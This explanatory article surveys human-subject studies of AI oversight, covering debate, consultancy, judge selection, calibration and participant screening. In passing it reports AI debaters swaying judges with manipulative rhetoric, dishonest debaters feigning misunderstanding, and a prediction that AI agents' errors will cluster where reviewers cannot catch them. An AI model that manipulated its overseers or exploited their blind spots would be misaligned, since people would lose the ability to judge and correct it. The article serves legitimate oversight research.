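# Running human-subject studies for AI oversight research

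## Why researchers test AI oversight on people, and how one such study runs

In a human-subject study of AI oversight, people judge answers from an AI system, or from someone playing the part of one, to questions whose true answers the researchers already know. The person deciding whether an answer is right is called the overseer, or judge, and each decision is a judgment. Researchers compare the judgments with the true answers to estimate how well people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and to learn which kinds of help improve that supervision.

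### Where human judgment enters, and where it may fail

Developers train large language models partly on people's preferences. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare several responses to the same prompt. The developer fits a second model to predict which response a rater would prefer, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. If raters have a consistent bias, such as favoring long or confident answers, the training rewards it. People also audit finished models and monitor them in use. Human judgment therefore enters at every stage, but Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, call its cognitive and social properties "strikingly under-examined".

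The arrangement works as long as raters can tell good work from bad. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it. In a 2018 talk, Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, described a large set of industrial robots, where a person can confirm that one small action by one robot has the expected result and still have no idea whether the robots as a whole are doing a good job. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect this problem to spread once AI systems match or exceed people on a wide range of tasks.

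Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when AI agents carry out safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect AI mistakes to look unlike human ones, so a reviewer's experience with colleagues would be of limited use. Both claims are predictions, but if they are right, an experiment that plants ordinary errors and counts how many of them people find will overstate how well people oversee AI.

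### Debate, consultancy and the other basic terms

Most proposals give the judge some help. In a debate, two AI systems, or two people standing in for them, argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. For example, if someone asks where to go on holiday, one debater might answer Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange without having known any of it beforehand. Researchers hope that a debater who lies will lose, because the opponent gains by exposing the lie.

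Researchers compare debate with a set-up called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge decides whether to believe it. In both set-ups the judge hears from someone better informed, so if judges do better with debate, the likely reason is that the debaters oppose each other.

Neither set-up tests much unless the advisers know more than the judge. Researchers can create this gap, called an information asymmetry, by letting the debaters read a source text, such as a short story, that the judge can't see. Sandwiching uses a gap that already exists. People who know less than the model oversee it on a task where experts can later say who was right. The method gets its name from the model's place between the non-experts and the experts.

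Judges usually report how sure they are as well as which answer they pick. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the judge is right. Someone who claims to be 80 per cent sure on each of a hundred questions is well calibrated if they get eighty right, and badly overconfident if they get fifty right. This matters for oversight because an overseer who knows when they are unsure can ask for more evidence or put off the decision. AISI also asks whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to judgments that raters are more certain of, which can only work if those judgments are also more accurate.

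### Irving and Askell's argument for experiments

Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that only experiments could show whether people judge well enough for AI oversight to work. They start from a plan for aligning AI, which means getting it to reliably do what people want. The plan is to ask people many questions, train a model on their answers, and optimise the AI system to score well according to that model. If people answered reliably, all the remaining uncertainty would be in the machine learning. But people have biases, lack specialist knowledge and can think only so much in the time they have.

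Debate might fix these failings, since a judge can often follow an argument that he or she could not have come up with. It might equally make them worse, since a judge who is happy to accept whatever confirms a prejudice will reward the debaters who supply it. Irving and Askell therefore suspect that debate corrects biases and extends reasoning when the judge is above some threshold of ability, and magnifies the faults when the judge is below it. They present the threshold as an intuition and concede that it could differ from question to question, or that the range of ability between the two outcomes could be very wide. They say that which side of the threshold people are on depends on the kind of question, the judge's training and the rules the debaters must follow.

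In 2019, language models could not sustain a debate in ordinary prose. Irving and Askell proposed starting with people in every role, two as debaters and one as judge, instead of waiting for better models. Researchers in human-computer interaction had long used a similar technique called the Wizard of Oz, in which a hidden person plays the machine, but in the debate experiments the participants know that the debaters are people. Using only people makes the experiment pure social science, so the paper calls for social scientists. OpenAI, where Irving and Askell both worked, said when it announced the paper that it planned to hire some full time.

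The requirements for a good experiment conflict with one another. Researchers must know the true answer to score the judge, but the false answer must be plausible, or the honest debater will win just because the other answer is obviously wrong. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must still be able to check something. A debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw would be useless, because the judge would have nothing to check. Human debaters should not reveal who is lying by their tone of voice or by pausing to invent a lie. They must also lie well, because researchers learn little about an AI system trained to debate by watching an honest person beat a clumsy liar.

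Irving and Askell had tried a few debates informally. In one game, the debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and, at the end, a single pixel from each. The honest debater won most of the time. However, the judge could ruin the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, which is hard for a human liar but might not be for an AI system. In another trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, and the layperson picked the liar. In a later debate on quantum computing, they let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge who read the transcript correctly identified the honest debater. The two debates differed in topic as well as procedure, so we can't tell whether the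 questions made the difference, and Irving and Askell do not present them as data.

Even the most careful study can score judges only on questions with known answers, but oversight will matter most on questions without them. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, which discusses debates that tolerate errors on some fraction ε of human judgments, asked how an experiment could verify ε when nobody has true answers to compare. Irving and Askell partly answer this kind of worry. They suggest starting with verifiable questions and moving towards harder ones, testing whether skill at judging carries over from one domain to another, and putting more trust in relative findings (such as one debate format beating another) than in absolute scores.

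### One study from start to finish

By 2026, language models could replace human debaters. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, needed people only as judges. The Brown University team wanted to know whether a debater can win verdicts through rhetoric, regardless of which side is right.

The study used four short detective stories without serious crimes, about a missing quarterback, a necklace, a briefcase and a school trophy. Each story has a known culprit. To make the wrong answer plausible, the team chose the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had most often voted guilty. Two language models then argued the case in six turns. Each side laid out facts from the story, accused its suspect, and then rebutted the other side. The models were told not to invent anything.

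For each of four stories, the team generated one plain debate and sixteen in which one side used a manipulative style, for a total of 68 debates. The sixteen covered four styles, each used by either the culprit's accuser or the innocent suspect's accuser, with two versions of each combination. The styles exploited general human tendencies to rely on what one hears early, mistake length for quality, miss faulty logic and trust technical-sounding language. Because the manipulation supported the true accusation as often as the false one, the team could separate its effect from the effect of being right.

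Two features of this preparation affect how the result can be interpreted. First, the team tested every manipulated debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Selecting rhetoric that had already swayed a model is close to the selection that Bowkis and colleagues expect from training, but it means that the size of the effect does not carry over to AI arguments in general. Second, the team changed only the manipulated speeches and kept the other side's fixed. This makes the comparison clean, but the opponent never had the chance to point out the manipulation, which is how debate is supposed to expose it.

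The study used a between-subjects design, in which each person sees only one condition; here, each person judged a single debate. (In a within-subjects design, each person sees several conditions.) Judges therefore could not guess the study's purpose by comparing a plain debate with a manipulated one. The analysis also needed no correction for a design effect, the loss of information when the same people supply many judgments. The drawback is that fifteen minutes of a participant's time yields only one judgment.

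Before collecting data, Liu and colleagues preregistered the study by publishing their hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and planned analysis on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. Preregistration keeps researchers from looking at the data and then choosing the hypothesis or exclusions that give the most striking result. The team did depart from its plan on several points, including the size of the bonus and a rule about fast readers.

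The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online service that supplies paid participants for short tasks. Participants had to be fluent in English and have a perfect approval record from earlier tasks. The 400 who finished lived in 35 countries, most commonly the United Kingdom, South Africa and Egypt, and had a median age of 30. The university's ethics board decided that the work did not formally count as human-subjects research, and so did not review it. Each participant earned $4.50 for an expected fifteen minutes, a rate of $18 an hour, plus $0.50 if they picked the side that accused the real culprit. The bonus rewarded a correct verdict but not an honest statement of confidence. Rewarding honesty about confidence would require a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which judges earn the most, on average, by reporting their true confidence.

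The session itself ran as follows.

1. Participants answered questions about their background, including any experience of judging debates, and read the instructions.
2. A comprehension check asked what the task was. Anyone who failed it twice could not go on and received no pay.
3. Everyone judged the same short practice debate and received immediate feedback, with an explanation of how to compare the two sides' evidence.
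4. The main debate opened one turn at a time. Each turn started a countdown, set at 600 words a minute, and the next turn stayed closed until the countdown ended and the participant marked the turn as read. The judges saw the debate and never the story, so the study had an information asymmetry.
5. Participants chose a side, rated their confidence from one to seven and, if they wished, explained their reasoning. They did not learn whether they were right.
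6. A story check asked what had happened in the story, with answers such as "A briefcase went missing."
7. Only then did the questionnaire mention bias, so that nobody went looking for it while judging.

The story check is an attention check, a question with an obvious answer that researchers use to remove people who are not reading. It removed two people. The team also excluded another 29 who had gone through the debate faster than 400 words a minute, which left 369 of the 400 judges. Judging by the countdowns, the debates were roughly 600 to 830 words long, so a person reading at that limit would finish in about two minutes or less. The attention check alone would have left nearly all of these fast readers in the sample.

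### What the verdicts showed

The team measured the effect of the manipulative style by modelling the log-odds that a judge chooses side A as α + βX, where X is +1 if side A used the style, −1 if side B did, and 0 in a plain debate. A β of zero would mean the style has no effect. The fitted β was 0.366 (p = .002). Under the fitted model, 69.3 per cent of judges choose side A when A is manipulative and 52.0 per cent when B is. The main result is half of that gap, a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulative side, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

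The plain debates support this finding less clearly. In them, 70.8 per cent of judges chose side A, slightly more than the 66.9 per cent who did so when A was manipulative. Only 72 judges saw a plain debate, so the 70.8 per cent figure is uncertain by about ten points either way and does not overturn the finding. But most of the evidence for a shift comes from comparing the two manipulated arrangements with each other, and much less from comparing them with the plain debates.

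None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect alone. The estimates ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, all towards the manipulated side. Extra length came closest to significance, with p = .052 before correction for multiple tests and .209 after it. The study probably had too little statistical power, which is the chance that a study of a given size detects a real effect. Between 72 and 76 judges saw each style. With standard errors of 5.5 to 5.8 points, a true effect of 8.6 points would pass the usual .05 threshold only about one time in three, even without the correction. So the study supports a claim about the four styles pooled together, but doesn't show which of them work.

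By the published counts, the judges were right in about 190 of 369 verdicts, or 51.5 per cent, and the share was the same in the plain debates. With two answers to choose from, that is barely better than chance. One reason may be that the judges could not look up any sentence of the story, whereas Irving and Askell had made checkable facts a condition of any useful debate. The result therefore describes judges who had little means of knowing the truth, and judges who were given quotations might be harder to sway.

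Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second, and they attribute the gap to speaking order. The design cannot support that conclusion because speaking order never varied within a story. The truthful side always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and second in the briefcase and trophy stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72 per cent on the quarterback story to 29 per cent on the briefcase story, so the gap may exist because the first two stories were easier to judge.

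The 107 judges who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. They were poorly calibrated, although a seven-point rating is not a probability and so allows only a rough test. Only 30 per cent of judges in manipulated debates could say afterwards which side had used manipulation, and 11 per cent could name the style. Those who recognised the manipulative side chose it less often than the other judges did (48 against 63 per cent), but they were no better at identifying the culprit.

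The researchers note that they told the models to use these styles, so the study does not show that models would learn them in training. They also note that detective stories may differ from, say, scientific questions.

Another team could have made nearly every choice differently. Liu and colleagues recruited judges from an online panel rather than hiring lawyers or experienced debate judges. They paid judges for correct verdicts but not for reporting their confidence honestly, gave them one practice round and no further training, and set a minimum reading time but no maximum. They did not show judges the story. They asked each person for only one judgment, which limited what the study could learn about four styles from 369 people. They used language models to choose the debates, but relied on human judges for the main result. They also had to decide how much of the plan, data and materials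 to publish. The choice of judges comes before most of the others because the training, time and pay people need depend on who they are.

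## Four views on who should act as the overseer

Liu and colleagues recruited their judges from an online panel. Other researchers prefer to train a few judges for weeks or recruit professionals to do their usual work, and many now use a weaker language model as the judge instead of a person. They disagree partly because of cost, but more because they differ on whom the judge in an experiment represents. One team can hold several of these views, as Liu and colleagues did when they screened debates with model judges before showing them to people.

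### Many online participants who each judge once

The case for laypeople is that they are already in the position every specialist would be in if an AI system outperformed them all. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the relevant situations as those in which people must assess matters outside their expertise, because answers are hard to verify there. When a layperson judges a present-day model, researchers can still score the layperson because somebody knows the answer. The speaker in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains the logic of this approach, called sandwiching. If a method raises non-experts to expert accuracy, that is evidence that experts using the same method could judge reliably beyond their own present level. The step from non-experts to experts is an extrapolation, and no experiment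 with laypeople can check it.

Carro and colleagues wanted questions that few participants could answer from memory. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules), and recruited non-specialists through Prolific.

Each person judged only one debate because a judge's beliefs carry over to the next one. The team wrote ten questions on each development, linked so that a person with a false general belief would tend to get the specific questions wrong. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably choose the wrong account of American policy on them in the 1970s. If a debate corrects that belief, the person already knows something relevant to the next supersonic question, and researchers can't tell what the second debate contributed. In the study by Liu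 and colleagues, the closing questions about bias would also have made anyone who judged a second debate look for tricks.

Judging once also keeps the verdicts independent. This takes many participants, but online participants are cheap. Liu and colleagues paid the 400 people who finished their study at most $2,000 in total, before platform fees. Carro and colleagues compared five procedures, each with judges who started out right and judges who started out wrong, and used separate people for each of the ten groups. A large pool also lets researchers study crowds as overseers. AISI asks whether pooling several raters' judgments gives a better training signal than using single raters. Pooling helps most when the raters make different mistakes, which is more likely among strangers than among people who learned the job together.

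Carro and colleagues concede that their task is structurally simple. It is difficult because the content is unfamiliar, but it doesn't require following long chains of reasoning, so their findings may not extend to the complex work where oversight matters most. They also limited each debater to 100 words a turn to keep participants' attention. That is sensible in a short online session, but it means that participants' patience limited how difficult the arguments could be. A study of this kind also doesn't measure how well its judges would do on their fiftieth debate.

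### A small group trained for weeks or months

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how their team at OpenAI gave up the online approach in the second half of 2019. The team had planned to have human debaters exchange statements of up to 350 characters and to show the transcripts to many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another online panel. They would then have compared the workers' accuracy with their accuracy before seeing any information and after seeing a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer.

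They dropped the plan partly because workers rushed through the tasks, even when the team screened for able ones, and partly because judges might need to question the debaters. If a hurried novice sides with the dishonest debater, researchers can't tell whether the debate format failed or the novice didn't follow the argument. The same mistake by an able judge with plenty of time is more likely to come from a flaw in the format, which researchers can then look for and fix. The team found that dishonest debaters pretended not to understand awkward questions, or claimed afterwards to have meant whatever suited them. It then designed new rules against each trick and ran more debates.

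Those rules are another reason to use trained judges, because researchers can't expect a newcomer to master them in a fifteen-minute session with one practice round. Debaters pick one disputed objection, hold a new round about it, and repeat this so that the judge decides the whole debate on one narrow final claim. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier stage of the debate and quote the answer as evidence of inconsistency. If the debaters concede every objection and raise no more, the judge should infer that the objections were probably sound and that the other claims had no obvious faults.

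People who favour training add that real overseers would be familiar with the task. A developer that relied on debate could select and train its judges, and would need only enough good ones to do the work. If debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability, as Irving and Askell suspect, results from a random sample of the public may reveal little about how the people a developer would employ would perform. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, whose group hired half of New York University's debate team for its human experiments, expects debate to need many people and a great deal of feedback, with investment on the scale that developers now put into reinforcement learning from human feedback.

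Training overseers also suits a demanding idea of oversight. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that whenever people rely on an answer, a person has fully understood why it is correct and has used the model only as a tool for reaching that understanding. The opposite is deference, which means accepting the AI's answer without an independent reason to. Fully understanding a hard question takes time, and probably some familiarity with the kind of argument involved.

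Barnes and colleagues found that even very able and motivated people could not judge a debate reliably after spending about an hour on it. The team then did most of its testing internally, which is fast but does not show how outsiders would do. Once the rules seemed to work, it planned to scale up the tests, bring in outside people to attack the rules and offer bounties for breaking them. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the human experiments with the debating team covered only one domain, questions about short stories. Results from a handful of people may also depend on who those people are. Members of a university debating team, unlike most people, have practised spotting weak arguments for years.

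### Professionals doing their own kind of work

Even a trained student has no career, client or caseload at stake. People who prefer professionals think that oversight depends on these stakes, and that researchers should therefore study it in real workplaces. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with judges and research attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County on an AI tool for checking default judgments, the rulings courts make when the person sued never responds.

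Their argument is about automation bias, people's tendency to rely blindly on a machine's recommendation. They consider it most damaging when people accept a wrong recommendation on a task they would have done correctly alone. Measuring that damage requires participants who can do the task alone. A layperson who knows no debt-collection law has little judgment for the tool to override, so a study of laypeople would miss the harm.

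Working habits matter as well. Lawyers are used to checking citations against their sources, so the team made the tool cite specific lines in the case file. That feature might not help someone who has never had to check a reference. The court's research attorneys also work under time pressure. The team estimates that they spend about four minutes on a case and must check more than a dozen legal requirements in it. A volunteer without that pressure might look up far more of the citations than a working attorney would.

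AISI describes a different job, auditing AI agents that might be working against their developers. Auditors will often be unfamiliar with the code they review. Nearly everything they see will be harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare case that isn't. Some of the evidence may be too sensitive for them to see. A study that shows each person one debate, with a wrong answer guaranteed to be on one side, leaves out all three conditions. Irving and Askell warned more broadly in 2019 that problems on the human side may appear only in realistic settings, such as discussions of questions that involve people's values.

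Professionals are hard to recruit, however, and even this team used 66 law students in place of the court's staff. The students had more time and resources than the staff do, and the researchers call the trial a conservative simulation of court review. The team also had to establish the correct answers itself, because time pressure may have distorted the court's past decisions. At least three research assistants checked each of 188 cases, and each check took about 14 minutes. This required more than 130 hours of work before scoring could begin.

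Professional experience does not remove bias either. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that courtroom judges are prone to anchoring (giving too much weight to the first figure or claim they hear), hindsight bias and errors in statistical reasoning. Irving and Askell note that some questions call for more kinds of expertise than any one person has, or for deeper expertise than anyone has. Once AI systems pose many such questions, professionals will often lack the expertise to judge them.

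### Weaker language models in place of people

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, replaced the human judges with language models weaker than or equal to the debaters, citing cost and speed of iteration. The Google DeepMind team used nine sets of questions, six procedures and four judge models, giving about two hundred possible combinations, though not all apply. A human version with seventy people per combination, roughly the number of judges Liu and colleagues had for each manipulative style, would need some 14,000 participants. The team could run its version with about five million model calls.

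Besides being fast, a model can judge in a fresh context, with no record of its earlier judgments. Liu and colleagues could therefore show the same models both the plain and the manipulated versions of a case. A person who had read the plain debate about the stolen necklace would recognise the case the second time.

Researchers can also control a model judge in ways they cannot control a person. Kenton and colleagues varied the judge from a small model to one as capable as the debaters, so they could see what happened as the gap in capability closed. Carro and colleagues, who used both human and model judges, wrote a true or a false belief into each model's instructions and built pairs of panels that were identical except for one member's belief. They collected more than 75,000 decisions from models and 507 from people.

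Some researchers see the model as an overseer in its own right, not a stand-in for a person. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) defines the judge as whoever makes the final decision about a debate, which can be a person, an AI system or both together. Training a model by debate takes far more verdicts than people can supply because people are, as Irving and Askell put it, slow and expensive compared with computers. Even the speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, who wants many more people involved, says that debate cannot scale without an AI model of the overseer. If a model will give most of the verdicts in practice, researchers should test how well models judge.

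Kenton and colleagues concede that language models may be unused to judging debates. Developers tune models largely on direct questions and answers, so a model may judge a debate worse than its general ability would suggest. They offered this as a hypothesis about the models of 2024, and asked for human studies to compare with their own. Carro and colleagues add that models had probably been trained on the facts behind their questions, whereas most of their human judges had not seen those facts before. They also told their models to argue from the assigned belief and to give it up if the debate supplied strong enough reasons. A model that changed its answer may therefore have been following one instruction over the other, rather than changing its mind as a person would. Collecting a thousand verdicts from one model gives a precise estimate of how that model judges, but does not correct for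 its blind spots.

### What would have to be true for each view to be right

Much of the dispute over selection and expertise is about whether the choice of judges changes only the scores or also the ranking of the methods. Suppose novices are right 55 per cent of the time with debate and 50 per cent with consultancy, and trained judges 85 and 80 per cent. Debate leads by five points in both groups, so a researcher comparing the two methods could use novices, who are cheaper. Now suppose trained judges gain fifteen points from debate and novices lose five. A researcher who used novices would then reject a method that works. Irving and Askell's threshold, if it exists, implies the second case. Judges who can barely follow the material may also guess under every method, which would hide a real difference between the methods.

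Pay, practice and time matter to the dispute because they might make one kind of judge perform like another. If a bonus for accuracy stops online workers from rushing, Barnes and colleagues' main complaint about them is much weaker. If judges improve greatly over their first twenty debates, a study that stops after one debate has measured beginners. More time could help a judge think, but AISI points out that slower raters also produce less training data, so a developer has to weigh the quality of judgments against their number. AISI also asks whether people can tell how much time a question deserves. The best policy is to answer very easy and very hard questions quickly and spend the time on those in between, but it isn't known whether people do this when they judge AI output.

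Screen design matters more when the overseer is a person than when it is a model. A person can overlook a citation, lose the thread of a long transcript or follow an assistant's advice without reading the argument, and AISI wants to know whether people tend to ignore AI help or follow it uncritically. A model that receives the whole transcript as text doesn't read a screen or rush to earn more, so researchers will have to study people to learn how layout and pay affect human judgment.

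The right sample size depends on how large an effect the researcher wants to detect. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide, because they thought honesty should have a clear and systematic advantage. They also found this target much quicker to check than a statistical comparison with baselines. Judges who were only guessing would get nine or more debates out of ten right about once in a hundred tries, so ten debates are enough to tell a method that meets the target from a useless one. Ten debates won't separate 90 per cent from 80, though, since judges who are right 80 per cent of the time would get nine or more right in over a third of such trials. Small groups therefore suit researchers who are still looking for gross failures, but measuring a modest bias, such as the 8.6-point shift that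 Liu and colleagues found, takes hundreds of judges.

Finally, whether a model can replace people depends on what the researcher wants from it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that model judges imitating particular people, based on their demographic profiles and beliefs about COVID-19, were more accurate than the people themselves. This supports using models as overseers but counts against using them as substitutes for people in an experiment, because a good substitute would make the same mistakes as the person.

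To test for that, researchers would have to show the same debates to models and to people and see whether both make mistakes on the same ones. Liu and colleagues came close by showing people debates that had swayed a model, and these swayed people as well. But they didn't show people any debates that had failed to sway a model. Those might have swayed people just as much, so we can't tell from the study whether the models' reactions predicted people's.

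## Recruiting and screening participants online

Researchers who recruit judges from an online panel must decide whose judgments to keep, because some participants skim the text or hand the question to a chatbot. Researchers screen participants using the panel's record of each person's past work, a qualification task (a paid test that people must pass before they enter the main study) and attention checks during the study. Screening gives cleaner data, but the study then measures the accuracy of the people who passed rather than of everyone who accepted the task.

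### Screening for a reading task

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether short arguments help people answer questions about stories they have not read. Most were science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Writers hired through the freelancing site Upwork read the story and argued for one answer in at most 500 characters, with up to three quotations. Judges then had 90 seconds to search the story. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, with the writers' quotations for both answers, or with quotations and arguments for both.

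The judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). To apply, workers needed at least 5,000 completed tasks, with 98 per cent of their work approved. Applicants then took a reading test of five short passages and ten questions, which paid $2 plus $1 for passing. Of the 400 who took it, 249 passed the 90 per cent threshold, and 194 of them went on to judge.

Screening continued during the study. About one task in ten was a catch trial, an attention check that looked like an ordinary question. In the conditions with quotations, the team made catch trials by attaching material from a different question to the wrong answer, so that anyone reading would notice the mismatch. Workers who had done at least five catch trials in a condition and got fewer than 60 per cent of them right could do no more tasks. This rule excluded 6.2 per cent of workers.

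A smaller pool of participants faced stricter screening. They judged arguments while the writers were still writing, and their verdicts determined the writers' bonuses. In the first test, 140 candidates read a 3,500-word passage and answered 15 questions, and 77 reached the 85 per cent pass mark. In the second, they judged timed questions with extra catch trials. Fifty-seven qualified by missing at most one catch trial and beating chance on the ordinary questions in at least two of the three conditions.

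Under that last rule, people who can only guess when given the story or the quotations, but who judge well with arguments, fail the test because they beat chance in only one condition. These are the people debate is meant to help. The team kept this pool's verdicts out of the main results, but the writers learned from them which arguments worked.

### Two null results for debate

The arguments did not help the main judges. The judges were right 63 to 70 per cent of the time with the story alone, 72 to 74 per cent with quotations, and 68 to 72 per cent with quotations and arguments, depending on how the team had picked the wrong answer.

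Parrish and colleagues suggest that the arguments helped little because the writers worked independently and so did not point out the faults in each other's cases. Mistrust may also have contributed. Of the 91 workers who answered a follow-up survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the beginning or after finding them too misleading. These 21 were about as accurate as the rest. The team also called the 90-second limit artificial, though pilot rounds with other limits gave similar results.

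The group tested the first explanation in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). New writers rebutted each argument, and judges gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals. This time the group hired its judges on Upwork to make sure each would finish a whole batch of tasks.

The advertisement drew 144 applicants. Each wrote two short paragraphs, one on whether logic or evidence is more helpful in assessing an argument, and one telling a persuasive story about a favourite fruit. The team rated 56 applicants as strong hires because they had answered both prompts thoughtfully, with few errors and with an example or other evidence. It hired 32 of them, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. All 32 judged a pilot round, and the team kept the 16 most accurate.

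Rebuttals did not help either. Judges could abstain, and under the first bonus scheme, which rewarded abstaining only mildly, 74.8 per cent of final verdicts were right without arguments and 72.2 per cent with arguments and rebuttals. The share of wrong verdicts was 17.5 per cent without them and 20.7 per cent with them. When the team rewarded abstaining more heavily, 13.3 per cent of verdicts were wrong without arguments and 13.7 per cent with them. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. The degrees of freedom in one published test imply that it covered only 13 judges, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

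Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the writers' work above seven out of ten on average and found that most rebuttals answered the other side, so poor writing is unlikely to explain why debate didn't help. They suspect the cause is the questions, some of which ask for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story. Both answers to such a question may be partly defensible, which leaves an honest debater with no decisive fact to quote. The researchers leave open the possibility that debate helps with highly technical material.

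Without arguments, the freelancers were right in about 81 per cent of their verdicts, excluding abstentions, compared with 72 to 74 per cent for the MTurk workers. Tighter screening may have contributed, but the freelancers also had five minutes instead of 90 seconds and could abstain when unsure. The arguments did not improve accuracy in either group, which is evidence against the idea that debate failed in the first study only because the judges were careless or weak readers.

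### Selecting judges by what they believe

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues screened participants by their beliefs to learn whether debate helps people who hold strong views. They used factual claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

Prolific had 39,736 members who met the basic conditions, which included living in the United States, good English and a stated position for or against COVID-19 vaccines. The team paid 650 of them to complete a survey about their background and beliefs. It shortlisted 158 whose answers were clear and consistent, while keeping a demographic balance, and then cut the list to 68 after checking how long and how thoroughly people had answered. Half of the 68 held mainstream scientific views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was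 man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The survey cost $1,973 including platform fees, or about $29 for each of the 68 judges.

In each session, a judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. After questioning the AI consultant or the two AI debaters for three rounds, the judge gave a second verdict. All 68 judges did consultancy sessions, and the team then chose 51 of them for the debate sessions, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

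Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, going from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The sceptics gained from both, ending at 69.0 per cent with debate and 64.3 per cent with consultancy, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judges with mainstream views improved from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent with debate but fell from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent with consultancy. The team's test of whether debate's advantage differed between the two groups was inconclusive (p = .13), so the larger advantage among mainstream judges may be due to chance.

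Judges were also better calibrated after debate. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Always answering "50 per cent" would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always answered 50 per cent.

### What selection does to these conclusions

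The team chose the debate judges from the consultancy judges based on the quality of their work, so some of debate's ten-point lead may come from better judges. Suppose every judge did the same number of consultancy sessions. Selection could then explain the whole lead only if the 17 people the team dropped had been right about 30 per cent of the time in consultancy, far worse than guessing. If they had been right half the time, the remaining 51 would have scored about 63 per cent in consultancy, and debate would still lead by about seven points. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead, but practice may account for some of the rest because everyone did consultancy before debate.

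The team chose the 16 freelancers in the two-turn study from 144 applicants for their accuracy at the task itself. The average applicant would score lower, and the general public lower still, so the freelancers' scores overestimate how well people in general can oversee AI.

The pilot scores of judges who pass screening overstate their accuracy, by an amount that depends on how much the scores reflect skill rather than luck. Suppose that judges' true accuracy averages 75 per cent, with a standard deviation of five points, and that each candidate judges 20 pilot questions. Luck alone then gives the scores a standard deviation of almost ten points. The top half of candidates will beat the average by about nine points in the pilot, but by only about two points on new questions. A short accuracy test therefore removes half the candidates for a small gain in accuracy, and researchers who reported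 the pilot scores of those who passed would badly overstate the judges' ability. Parrish and colleagues avoided this mistake by measuring accuracy again in the main experiment.

A reading test is less of a problem if participants take it before the experiment. If researchers randomly assign people to debate or consultancy after the test, the comparison is fair for people who can pass it. The result may not hold for those who can't, if Irving and Askell are right about a threshold of ability. The two null results suggest that judges who pass a reading test may still fall below any such threshold, at least for questions about stories.

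### Judges who consult a chatbot

The 2022 studies took place before chatbots were in wide use. Workers who did not want to read an argument could guess, but catch trials usually exposed them. Now they can paste the debate into a chatbot and submit its verdict. This is a more serious problem for oversight experiments than for most surveys, because a model replaces the human judge without the researchers knowing, and the model may have outside knowledge that the experiment was designed to withhold from the judge.

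In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of MTurk workers had used a language model on a text-summarising task, where using one is tempting. More recent measurements show much less use on Prolific but a great deal on MTurk.

The best figures for Prolific come from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 workers with the workers' Prolific records, which covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68 per cent of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, they had used it for only 1 per cent of submissions. Five per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions.

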